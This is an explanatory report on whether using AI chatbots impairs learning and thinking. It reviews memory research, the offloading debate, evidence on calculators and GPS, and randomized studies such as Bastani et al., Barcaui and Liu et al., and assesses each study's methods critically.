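# Does using AI impair thinking and learning? Evidence on typical users, motivated users and whole populations

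## What the question means and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and answers on request. Chatbots that run on them have become ordinary tools for schoolwork and office work since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. People now give these tools essays, problems and decisions that they used to work through themselves. Psychologists, economists and education researchers have studied whether this makes people worse at thinking and learning. So far, some studies have found losses, some have found gains, and some have found no measurable effect.

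A hypothetical student has to write an essay on carbon capture. She asks a chatbot for a draft, tidies the wording and hands it in. The essay earns 78 points, ten more than she usually gets. Three weeks later she sits an exam on the same subject without a computer and scores 52, while classmates who wrote their own essays average 60. The essay mark measures her assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task while AI is available, and the exam measures her unaided performance, which is how well she does afterwards without it. This report uses unaided performance as its main measure of learning.

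Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and learning as the fairly permanent changes that let someone remember the material later and apply it in new situations. It reviews decades of experiments and finds that people sometimes learn a good deal while their scores stay flat, and sometimes improve quickly in practice but retain little. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) says that AI research often blurs this distinction. One of its examples is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that set out to measure "student learning" but reported "academic performance".

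Assisted performance still matters. An employer who wants a finished report and expects the tool to remain available may reasonably care about little else. Unaided performance matters when the tool fails, when someone has to notice that its answer is wrong, or when next term's course builds on this term's. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) ask organizations whether, if the assistant stopped working for a week, their staff would do as well as they did before they had it.

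### Five claims inside one question

"AI impairs thinking" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish between acquiring skills and knowledge, losing skills, and basic mental abilities. Critical thinking and self-knowledge also need to be treated separately, which makes five claims.

1. **People learn less from a task when AI helps with it.** Testing this takes one group that does the task with AI, a comparable group that does it without, and an unaided test for everyone, preferably after a delay.
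2. **A skill that someone already has decays.** This is deskilling. The evidence has to come from people who were competent to begin with, and it needs a measurement of their unaided work before they had AI and another after a period of use. A trainee who never picks up the skill at all has a different problem, for which Riva and colleagues use the term "never-skilling".
3. **People exercise critical thinking less.** Here the evidence lies in what someone does during the task, such as checking a source or catching an error that the researchers planted. A person may stop checking and remain perfectly able to check, so a poor exam result settles nothing. Surveys that ask people how hard they think are only as good as people's insight into their own habits.
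4. **People misjudge what they know.** Researchers need each person's own estimate alongside the actual score. Someone can learn less and be aware of it, or learn just as much and come away overconfident. Cash and colleagues list as an open question whether people will mistake a chatbot's output for their own thinking.
5. **General mental capacity declines.** This claim concerns abilities that serve many tasks, such as selective attention or working memory (holding information in mind while using it). It would take years of data, and tests that have nothing to do with the work people gave to AI.

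Cash and colleagues expect general capacity to hold up better than particular skills, mainly because it seems hard to raise or lower. Programmes designed to raise it have mostly improved scores on the trained tasks and little else. They note that schooling appears to change it modestly, and they leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

Most studies test whether people learn less from a task when they use AI. An experimenter can do that in an afternoon, whereas deskilling takes months to show and a change in general capacity might take a generation. Riva and colleagues note that the evidence they reviewed mostly comes from measuring individuals over minutes to weeks. A lower quiz score after one lesson with a chatbot is therefore evidence about that lesson, not evidence that anyone's working memory has shrunk. The studies are also limited in scale.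 *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an illustrative selection of controlled studies, each with at most about a thousand participants. AI companies have records of what people ask for in millions of conversations, but those records include no test of what people can do afterwards without AI.

### Offloading, and why effort can help memory

What the student did with her essay is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head (a list, a calculator, a chatbot) to reduce the mental work a task requires. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives everyday examples, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Offloading is very common and usually sensible. Researchers disagree about whether the attention it frees goes into harder thinking.

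For learning, the worry is more specific. An essay assignment produces both an essay and whatever the writer remembers from writing it. A chatbot can supply only the essay, so if that memory comes from doing the work, a writer who skips the work won't form it.

There is good evidence that some learning comes from doing the mental work. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it in four consecutive study periods. Another read it in one period, then spent three periods writing down everything they could remember, with no feedback. A third read it in three periods and took one such test. On a final test five minutes later, the students who had only read did best, recalling 83 percent of the passage against 71 percent for those who had tested themselves three times. When the final test came a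 week later, the self-testers recalled 61 percent against the rereaders' 40 percent, even though they had read the passage only about three and a half times and the rereaders had read it about fourteen times.

The rereaders had also been more confident. At the end of the first session, they rated how well they would remember the passage in a week at an average of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the students who later remembered far more.

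Each recall test lasted ten minutes and each reading period five, so the self-testers spent longer on the material overall. The pair's other experiment controlled for this by making every period seven minutes, and the students who practiced recall still scored higher after a week, 56 percent to 42. Psychologists call this the testing effect, or retrieval practice. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* reports that later meta-analyses have confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller than in these two experiments.

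Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain why the harder method works better by distinguishing two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something at a given moment. Storage strength is how firmly it is connected to everything else the person knows, and it slows forgetting. Performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength. Rereading raises retrieval strength quickly, so it looks and feels effective, but it adds little storage strength when the material is still easy to recall. Recalling the material after it has begun to fade adds much more.

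They call these conditions desirable difficulties. Besides self-testing, their list includes spreading study over several sessions, mixing topics instead of finishing one before starting the next, and varying the circumstances of practice. They also describe a generation effect: people remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if they are shown it. A chatbot makes it very easy to look things up, and on this account a student who looks up what she could have worked out loses a chance to learn.

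But Bjork and Bjork stress that difficulties must be "desirable", and say that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the background to respond to it. A student who cannot follow the first paragraph of a paper on carbon capture gains nothing from staring at it for an hour. A chatbot that explains the paragraph removes an obstacle to learning, but one that writes her argument for her removes work she would have learned from. The psychology of memory therefore predicts that AI's effect on learning depends on which part of the work it takes over. Experiments are needed to find out what happens when people choose that part for themselves.

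### How to read a result

If a student uses a chatbot and scores 52, comparing her with her classmates cannot show whether the chatbot caused the score, because she might have scored 52 without it. Experimenters get around this problem by choosing at random who has the tool. Contractor and Reyes, for example, ran two computer rooms at the same hour and drew at random which one could use AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write about it, then took a test without AI, and took another a week later. With enough people, random assignment spreads talent, motivation and lack of sleep about evenly across the rooms, so a difference in scores too big to be luck comes from having the tool.

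The measured effect of AI depends heavily on what the control group, the people without AI, does instead. A chatbot might produce better results than a worksheet but worse results than a good teacher. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, re-examined the studies behind two prominent meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education. One was retracted by its journal in April 2026, and the other is the one that Yan and colleagues criticize. That second meta-analysis includes 63 comparisons between a ChatGPT group and a control group, of which only six clearly gave both groups similar teaching methods, similar practice for the test and similar time. Twenty failed on at least one of these, and the remaining 37 were described in too little detail to tell. In seven comparisons, the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. In one of those, on translation, one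 group translated with the chatbot while the other worked by hand, so the result measures assisted performance.

Tests come on different scales, so researchers usually express a difference in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. Suppose the control group in an exam averages 60 points with an SD of 15, which in a typical bell-shaped distribution puts about two-thirds of students between 45 and 75. If the AI group averages 57, the effect is

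(57 − 60) / 15 = −0.2 SD.

A drop of about 0.2 SD would move a student in the middle of the class from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Education trials rarely produce large effects. Contractor and Reyes quote a review of 747 randomized trials with standardized tests in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. The gap of 14 percentage points after a week in Roediger and Karpicke's equal-time experiment was much larger, at 0.83 SD, but it comes from a laboratory test on one short text.

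Such a figure is less reliable when the sample is small. With 30 people in each group, chance alone produces a gap of at least a quarter of an SD, in either direction, about one time in three. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD fairly reliably takes nearly 400 people per group. Small studies that find "no significant difference" therefore often can't rule out a difference large enough to matter to a school.

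Random assignment settles who may use AI. It does not settle who does, or how. The access effect is the average difference made by offering people AI, counting those who use it badly, well or not at all. (Economists call it the intent-to-treat effect.) Imagine that a college offers a chatbot to 100 students. Forty ignore it, and nothing changes for them. Another forty have it produce their answers, which is delegating use, and each loses 0.3 SD on the exam. The last twenty ask it for hints, explanations and criticism while doing the work themselves, which is tutoring use, and each gains 0.3 SD. The access effect is

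(40 × 0 + 40 × (−0.3) + 20 × 0.3) / 100 = −0.06 SD.

These numbers are invented. Dividing the access effect by the share who took up the offer, 60 percent, gives the average effect among users, −0.1 SD. This assumes that the offer makes no difference to those who ignore it and that nobody in the control group uses a chatbot. Both figures are valid, but they measure different effects. A college deciding whether to allow chatbots mostly needs the access effect because, as Contractor and Reyes point out, it can permit AI but cannot make students use it.

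Much of the public argument rests on weaker evidence than this, such as surveys taken at a single point in time. If such a survey finds that the heaviest chatbot users have the lowest marks, it cannot show why. Heavy use may have lowered the marks, or students who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot for help. Or a third factor, such as a night job that leaves little time for study, could have caused both.

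Favorable findings have the same problem. If students who ask for explanations outscore those who ask for finished answers, the explanations may have helped, or keener students may be more likely to ask for them. This is called selection, a difference between groups that exists because different kinds of people chose them, not because of what the groups did. Selection can also affect randomized experiments. Fan notes that when researchers assign access to AI by chance and then observe how people use it, the participants still choose their own style of use. Comparing the AI group with the control group is sound in such a trial, but comparing people who used AI as a tutor with people who delegated work to it has the same weakness as the survey.

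Someone who studied only the twenty tutoring users at the imaginary college would find a real gain of 0.3 SD, even though the offer lowered the overall average. This report uses "the outlier problem" to mean the error of judging a tool's usual effect from people who use it unusually well. It is not an established technical term.

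## Does handing over a task mean thinking less?

The usual worry about chatbots rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People gain skills by practicing, and keep them the same way.
2. When AI does a task, the person who would otherwise have done it misses the practice.
3. People don't replace that practice with other thinking that is equally useful.

If all three are true, people's skills will decline. Kirschner makes a similar argument in *Offloading?*, starting with a contrast between a chatbot and a sheet of paper. Someone who writes down the intermediate steps of a calculation still does the calculation, and the paper only saves them from remembering each step. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize an article doesn't decide what matters in it or how the points fit together. Kirschner reserves "offloading" for the first case and calls the second "outsourcing". Other researchers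 use "offloading" for both. Kirschner's "outsourcing" is much the same as delegating use.

### Practice, and when AI removes it

There is good evidence that skills fade without practice. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies of people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. They had lost almost nothing right after training, but after a year they had lost about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones. Krakauer estimates that half of the eventual loss comes within about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. He also cites research on airline pilots, which found that their skill at flying by hand was far more closely related to how much they had recently done it than to their total experience.

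The meta-analysis describes people who gave up a skill completely, but an office worker who has a chatbot write half of her emails still writes the other half. Krakauer also suggests that a faded skill can recover if the person takes it up again soon enough. In the Bjorks' terms, its retrieval strength has dropped but its storage strength remains.

Whether AI removes practice depends on what people ask it for. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a math problem. She could have the AI submit an answer for her, solve the problem so she can study the solution, give her an explanation, or only suggest how to start. She gets no practice in the first case and nearly all of it in the last. Handing over a task also takes away no practice if the person was never going to do it, as when a tourist with no plans to learn Thai has a chatbot translate a menu.

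### Is there a fixed amount of thinking to do?

The most disputed premise is that people don't replace the lost practice. In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that many critics of chatbots assume there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so any thinking a chatbot does leaves less for its user. The name, which he credits to Louis Anslow of the Pessimists Archive, adapts the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. In fact, jobs can create more jobs, as when a new car factory creates demand for mechanics. Masley argues that thinking likewise gives people more to think about.

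One of Masley's examples is watching a film. A viewer could close her eyes and imagine a story instead, but she would have to invent the plot, music, lighting and costumes herself. She leaves that work to other people when she watches a film, and nobody calls her lazy. Masley remembers seeing *The Lord of the Rings* as a child and thinking about nothing else for days. The adults who made it gave him far more to think about than he could have made up.

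He also uses chatbots as research assistants, having them search for sources on a topic and then reading and checking the sources himself. He says human research assistants don't make their employers stupid, and he sees no reason why a chatbot doing the same job would.

Both examples show that someone can hand over mental work and end up thinking more. They are weaker evidence about skills, since the film gave Masley plenty of ideas but didn't teach him to compose music. The research assistant example works because he did the reading himself. If he had also asked for the conclusions, he would have had much less to think about.

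Masley also draws on the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. It holds that a person's mind includes both their brain and some of the tools they think with. A phone that stores a friend's number does the same job as a memory of the number, so Masley finds it somewhat arbitrary whether the number is stored in neurons or circuits. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* reports that Clark recently restated the idea, saying that it makes no difference to the brain where or how things get done. Masley extends the point to the physical world. Grocery stores have similar layouts and keyboards have the same order of keys, so people can spend their attention on something more interesting.

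If the thesis is right, testing people without AI looks a little like testing them with part of their mind removed. But the thesis doesn't change what they can do when the tool is missing or wrong. Transformer gives the example of relying on Google Maps, on the condition that the directions are always available and rarely mistaken. A stored phone number easily meets that standard, but a chatbot's account of a legal dispute may not, and its user needs some knowledge of her own to notice when it is wrong.

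Masley doesn't think people should hand over everything. He lists five cases in which it is bad to outsource thinking:

- It builds tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) that the person will need later, as homework does.
- It expresses care for someone, as when a partner asks for help and mostly wants attention.
- It is a valuable experience in itself, such as thinking over a film afterwards.
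- Faking it would be deceptive, as with messages on a dating app.
- It concerns a problem that is extremely important to get right, and the person doesn't fully trust whoever or whatever would do it for them.

Masley concedes a good deal to the pessimist about tacit knowledge, accepting that a student who outsources her homework loses something she won't get back by thinking about other things.

In January 2026 another blogger replied to Masley in *Outsourcing thinking*. The two agree about nearly everything on the list, and the reply also accepts that chatbots don't use up a fixed supply of thinking. They disagree about how broadly the five cases apply. Masley's example of a deceptive message comes from a dating app, but the reply extends the case to personal communication in general, because people expect the words they receive to be the sender's own. It makes an exception for "functional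 text" such as recipes, documentation and computer code. It also counts planning a vacation among the experiences worth having.

The larger disagreement is about routine work. As a piano student, the blogger tried to learn jazz improvisation by improvising, and kept playing much the same riffs. A tutor explained that good improvisers learn existing tunes by heart, repeating them until the chords and motifs are familiar enough to recombine. The blogger thinks office work can be similar. A researcher who hands all of a project's administration to a chatbot has more time for research, but may feel less ownership of the project and know less about it when a big decision comes up.

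This reply shows that the pessimist can agree with Masley that it's a fallacy to assume a fixed amount of thinking, and still argue that people lose skills they stop practicing. A pianist who gives up practice for chess may think as hard as ever, but her playing will still get worse.

Neither writer shows how much of daily life builds useful knowledge. The blogger offers no evidence that doing one's own project administration leads to better decisions, though someone could test this. Masley offers no evidence that people who hand over such work think about something better instead. The blogger also says the argument rests partly on values, and a study of learning couldn't settle whether a person ought to enjoy planning a vacation.

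### Skills and general capacities

Cash and colleagues distinguish particular skills, such as arithmetic or flying an airplane, from the basic abilities that support them all. This distinction helps show what is right in each position. If any hard thinking strengthened the whole mind, Masley's reply would be enough, because people could hand over their essays and keep their minds strong by thinking hard about something else.

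But mental training mostly improves the trained task, and a review that Cash and colleagues cite found that any limited gains on other tasks seem to come from using existing capacity more efficiently rather than increasing it. This counts against Masley's argument, because new thinking in one area probably won't preserve a skill in another. It also counts against the more alarming versions of the pessimist's case, because losing one skill probably won't damage the underlying abilities. Cash and colleagues leave open whether offloading changes how willing people are to make the effort to think.

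### Calculators, satellite navigation and web search

Masley suggests that people who have never worried about Google Maps replacing their thinking have little reason to object when a chatbot gives directions. If so, it matters how the older tools affected their users.

Calculators have the best record. Many teachers expected them to do harm. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a mid-1970s survey in which 72 percent of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. Kirschner still says that people who rely on calculators lose fluency in arithmetic, but Kelly and Burkell find a lack of empirical evidence for that claim.

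*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) drew on 66 meta-analyses of how to teach mathematics to children aged 9 to 14. It concluded, as quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, that students can get better at doing arithmetic without a calculator when teachers combine calculators with mental and other methods. These students also tend to use the calculator less, and more sensibly. The review rates this evidence as strong.

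That finding is about calculators in lessons that still include a lot of arithmetic. In *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, the Education Endowment Foundation gives the example of pupils who learn to estimate the answer to a tricky calculation before using a calculator. It also says that primary pupils should not use calculators every day. According to The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up*, a US government panel said in 2008 that children's fluency will suffer to the extent that calculators keep them from making basic calculations automatic. So calculators seem to do no harm, and some good, where teachers make sure that pupils keep practising arithmetic. The evidence includes little about what happens where nobody does.

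The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring, but it is also weak. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well, with a correlation of −0.18, and to rate their own sense of direction lower, with a correlation of −0.25. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) The first correlation is small, since GPS use would account for only about 3 percent of the differences between people in how well they know their surroundings. GPS use had no clear relationship with how well people found their way. The review rated 69 percent of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

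The results also depend on the type of study. In six experiments, researchers had some people find their way with GPS and then tested what they knew of the area. GPS users did worse in two, better in two, and about the same in two. But all five studies that asked people how much they normally use GPS found that heavier users knew less. This could be because people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Regular GPS use could also slowly weaken people's navigation skills over years, which a short experiment would miss.

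Following the same people over time can help decide between these explanations. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and retested 13 of them about three years later. Those who had used GPS more between tests showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Their heavier use did not stem from feeling that they had a poor sense of direction, which Dahmani and Bohbot take as a sign that GPS caused the decline. However, the retested group was small, and the researchers had not originally planned a second test.

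Larger studies have found mixed results. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 822 people with a mobile game that predicts real-world wayfinding and found no significant link between relying on GPS and performance. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, found that people who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a virtual environment, but only 61 people took that test. Their scores were not significantly related to how often they used turn-by-turn directions. Topete and colleagues say that poor navigation could lead people to depend on GPS, that depending on GPS could make them worse at navigating, or both.

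They also found that people said they used GPS less in familiar places, and that they most often used it for traffic and arrival times. Used this way, GPS adds to what drivers know rather than replacing it, because even someone who knows a city well can't know from memory that there has just been a crash on the highway.

Web search mainly affects what people remember. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes two of the best-known findings. In work by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, people who thought they could look a fact up again were sometimes better at recalling where it was stored than what it said. Another team, Fisher, Goddu and Keil, found that people who search the internet can come away overrating how much they know without it. It is reasonable to remember where to find something and rely on a search engine for the rest. Mistaking what a search engine can find for what one knows is a bigger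 problem, because people who do it won't know when they need to look something up.

### When a tool can do the whole task

Kelly and Burkell compare these tools by how much of a task each one takes over. A calculator does a routine step within a larger problem, and the student still has to work out what to calculate. Satellite navigation does most of the job of navigating, because it plans the route and gives the instructions. Generative AI can correct the spelling in an essay or write the whole essay. If it writes the essay, the student misses practice in analyzing material and building an argument, skills that matter more to schools than spelling or long division.

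*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly compares generative AI with earlier tools, which stored information and did calculations but left people to compose their own thoughts. Generative AI can do the composing as well. According to the paper, it is still an open empirical question whether this will make its effects different.

The order in which people learn may matter too. Kelly and Burkell note that children typically learn basic arithmetic before their teachers let them use calculators, whereas a new driver may use satellite navigation from the start and never learn to manage without it. Krakauer has built a mathematical model of this. Its main equation describes how competence, meaning how well someone would do without the tool, changes over time:

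change in competence = r(1 − x)(M − c) − μxc

Here c is the person's current competence and x is the share of the steps they leave to the tool. The constant r sets how fast competence grows when they do the work themselves, and μ sets how fast it declines when they hand the work over. M is the most competence a person can build while using the tool, and it depends on how much of how the tool works they can reconstruct in their head. Krakauer treats M as high for a map or an abacus and low for satellite navigation, where users can't see how the system arrives at a route.

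If r and μ are equal and a person's habits stay fixed, competence settles where the two terms balance, at c = (1 − x)M. With a tool as transparent as a map (M = 1), someone who does 80 percent of the steps herself ends up with a competence of 0.8, and someone who does 20 percent ends up at 0.2.

In Krakauer's full model, people rely on the tool more once their competence falls below a threshold, which can reduce their competence further. As a result, an adult who learned arithmetic before getting a calculator can keep doing it by hand, while a child who had the same calculator first may never learn. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators, and programming before coding agents (AI systems that write software).

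The model shows that such a trap is possible, but it can't show that chatbot users are in one. The tipping points depend on the values Krakauer chose for the constants, and he says the evidence for two stable states is only correlational. The model also leaves out most of what Masley cares about. Reconstructing and checking a tool's output counts as doing the work oneself, but the equation doesn't include spending the time saved on a different problem.

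### Where the freed effort goes

People can put the effort a tool saves them into learning if they have a reason to. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes three earlier experiments on offloading, each with 172 participants. Offloading improved people's performance on the task at hand, but they did worse on a memory test that they weren't expecting. When the experimenters made people offload but told them about the test in advance, the loss almost vanished. People could still memorize the material while using the tool, but mostly didn't try when they expected no test. Cash and colleagues similarly conclude that people remember less of what they can look up on a computer, at least partly because they put less effort into learning it.

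Most people who use a chatbot at work don't expect to be tested on the result. Students do expect exams, but the exam may be weeks away when the assignment is due tomorrow. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found that students came to spend less time on the kinds of math problem that a chatbot can easily solve, which suggests that AI does free up time. But the study's records can't show what students did with the time they saved, such as whether they studied something harder or went to bed earlier.

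Testing people only on the work they handed over to AI could miss a gain elsewhere. Masley might get worse at searching an academic database but know more about his subject because he spent the saved time reading. A fair test of his argument would let people choose how to spend the time AI saves them, then examine them without AI on both the work they handed over and whatever they did instead.

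## Experiments in which AI help lowered later unaided performance

In three randomized studies, people who had done a task with AI then did worse at the same kind of task without it. The participants were high-school students in Turkey, undergraduates in Brazil and adults recruited online in the United States.

### GPT-4 in Turkish math classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in the fall of 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, together covering about 15 percent of the term's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, and the students worked through practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice work and the exam counted toward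 students' grades.

Classes differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second set also had laptops with "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and required the model to give hints but never the full solution. The school assigns students to ordinary classes at random, so assigning whole classes to a tool was close to assigning individual students at random. The main analysis excludes the honors classes, which the school fills differently.

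Both tools raised practice scores, GPT Base by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group.

The percentages look large because all of these scores were low. In the study's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the control group averaged 28 points out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by about 14 points and lowered exam scores by about 5. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 36 points and left exam scores within half a point of the control group's. The margin of error for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better.

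The 17 percent figure comes from a model that adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teacher and who marked the exam. A simpler comparison, which the researchers also registered in advance, gave a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base students did worse because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and copied its answers without working on the problems. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Students also copied arithmetic errors about as readily as faulty reasoning, though arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot taught them wrong methods. GPT-4 was poor at this material in 2023, and when the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But if bad teaching were the cause,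 students should have struggled most on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of method, even though those errors did lower practice scores.

The same analysis gives a rough estimate of how a more accurate chatbot would have affected scores. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated gain in practice is 36 points, as large as GPT Tutor's, and the estimated loss on the exam is 3.5 points. The loss estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be zero. Current chatbots seldom get school math wrong, so the 17 percent figure may overstate the harm they would do in the same classroom.

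Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group but didn't think they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the control group. GPT Base also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam.

The main weakness of this study is that the exam came at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure what students remembered a week later. Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest that an immediate exam could understate the harm from easy practice. The school was also fairly privileged, and about three-quarters of the students had two parents with college degrees.

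Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, including one of the researchers from the Turkish study, later tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week after they had practiced math on a learning platform, with or without AI help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that the most encouraging results came when the AI was part of a program that required students to master material before moving on. Even those gains were only marginally significant.

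### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) waited much longer before testing. He randomly divided 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university into two equal groups and gave them two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. One group could use ChatGPT largely as they liked, though a short notice asked them to verify its claims and not to copy text word for word. The other group could use notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search, but no chatbots. All the students gave their talks to small groups of classmates.

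About 45 days later, Barcaui gave the students a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions, so nobody could make up for weak learning by cramming. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the other group 68.5 percent.

The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, 3.2 hours on average against 5.8. Barcaui adjusted for this statistically and estimated that the gap would have shrunk from 11 percentage points to 6.5 if both groups had studied equally long. That would mean shorter study time accounts for about two-fifths of the loss.

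That estimate is uncertain, however. The students reported their own hours, perhaps inaccurately. The two groups' study times also overlapped very little, so relatively few students in either group can have studied for about 4.5 hours, the point at which Barcaui compares them. One of the published statistics on study time is also inconsistent with the averages printed beside it.

It's also debatable whether to adjust for study time. If students with ChatGPT stop after three hours because their slides are finished, then stopping early is part of ChatGPT's effect on their learning. If a college offered the tool, its students would lose the full 11 points. The adjusted figure measures how much students learn from each hour of study. Contractor and Reyes tested this by giving both groups the same limited time, and the students with AI learned more.

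Barcaui's study has other problems. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. They were split almost evenly between the groups (43 with ChatGPT and 42 without), but the students who came back may have differed from those who didn't. Nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT avoided chatbots, although if some of them cheated, the true effect is probably larger than measured. Barcaui is also unclear about how much of the tested material each student had studied. He writes that each student received one topic at random, but also that everyone studied the same set of topics, and the test covered the whole set.

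He also claims that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he can't establish this from his data because he did not test anyone right after they studied. His graph of forgetting starts both groups at 100 percent. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate.

### Three short experiments with adults

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied many more people for a much shorter time. They recruited 1,222 adults through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and ran three experiments of about 15 minutes or less each.

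In experiment 1, 354 people solved fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had a sidebar with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the AI group lost access to the assistant, and both groups did the same three final problems alone. Participants could skip problems without losing money. The AI group solved 57 percent of the final problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 73 percent and skipped 11 percent.

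This comparison has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but those in the AI group could copy enough answers to stay in. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If everyone removed had failed all three final problems, including them would put both groups at about 55 percent of those problems solved, so the exclusions could explain the whole gap.

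Liu and colleagues point out the problem themselves, and they fixed it in experiment 2. They had 667 people first try three easy fraction problems without help, and dropped those who got none right. Together with the attention check, this removed 41 people from each group. The AI group then solved 71 percent of the final problems and the control group 77 percent. This gap was smaller than before but still larger than chance would easily produce. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10 percent against 7, but that difference could well be due to chance. The better fraction experiment therefore supports the claim that people performed worse after using AI, but it doesn't establish that they gave up more overall.

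In Experiment 3, 201 people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice comprehension questions, such as how one text's author would respond to the other. The AI group had AI help with five questions and then answered three alone. They got 76 percent of those three right, compared with 89 percent for the control group. They also skipped 8 percent, compared with 1 percent for the control group. Any answer given within five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. In this experiment, the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

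Uneven dropout may also have skewed the comparison. The AI group was larger in all three experiments, with 644 people in total against 578 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seventeen. But more people could also have quit when they had to work without AI, which would leave a control group of unusually able or patient people.

Liu and colleagues checked whether uneven dropout could explain their results. In experiment 2, they compared only people who had solved all three easy problems, and the AI group still did worse, at 78 percent versus 85 percent. The groups had also solved and skipped similar numbers of problems before the AI became available. In experiment 3, they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, and a gap of 11 percentage points remained. That check is less convincing because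 the groups could be compared on only one question beforehand.

The table puts the results of all three studies on the same scale.

| Comparison with the control group | People analyzed | When the test came | Difference in unaided score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | 562 | Same session | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | 597 | Same session | −0.01 SD |
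| Barcaui | 85 | 45 days later | −0.68 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 1 | 307 | Immediately | −0.42 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 2 | 585 | Immediately | −0.19 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 3 | 168 | Immediately | −0.42 SD |

The most trustworthy estimates, for GPT Base and experiment 2, are both losses of about 0.2 SD and come from large groups and careful comparisons. The larger losses come from small samples or, in experiment 1, from a flawed comparison. Barcaui's margin of error runs from 0.24 to 1.12 SD, so the true loss could be anywhere from modest to very large.

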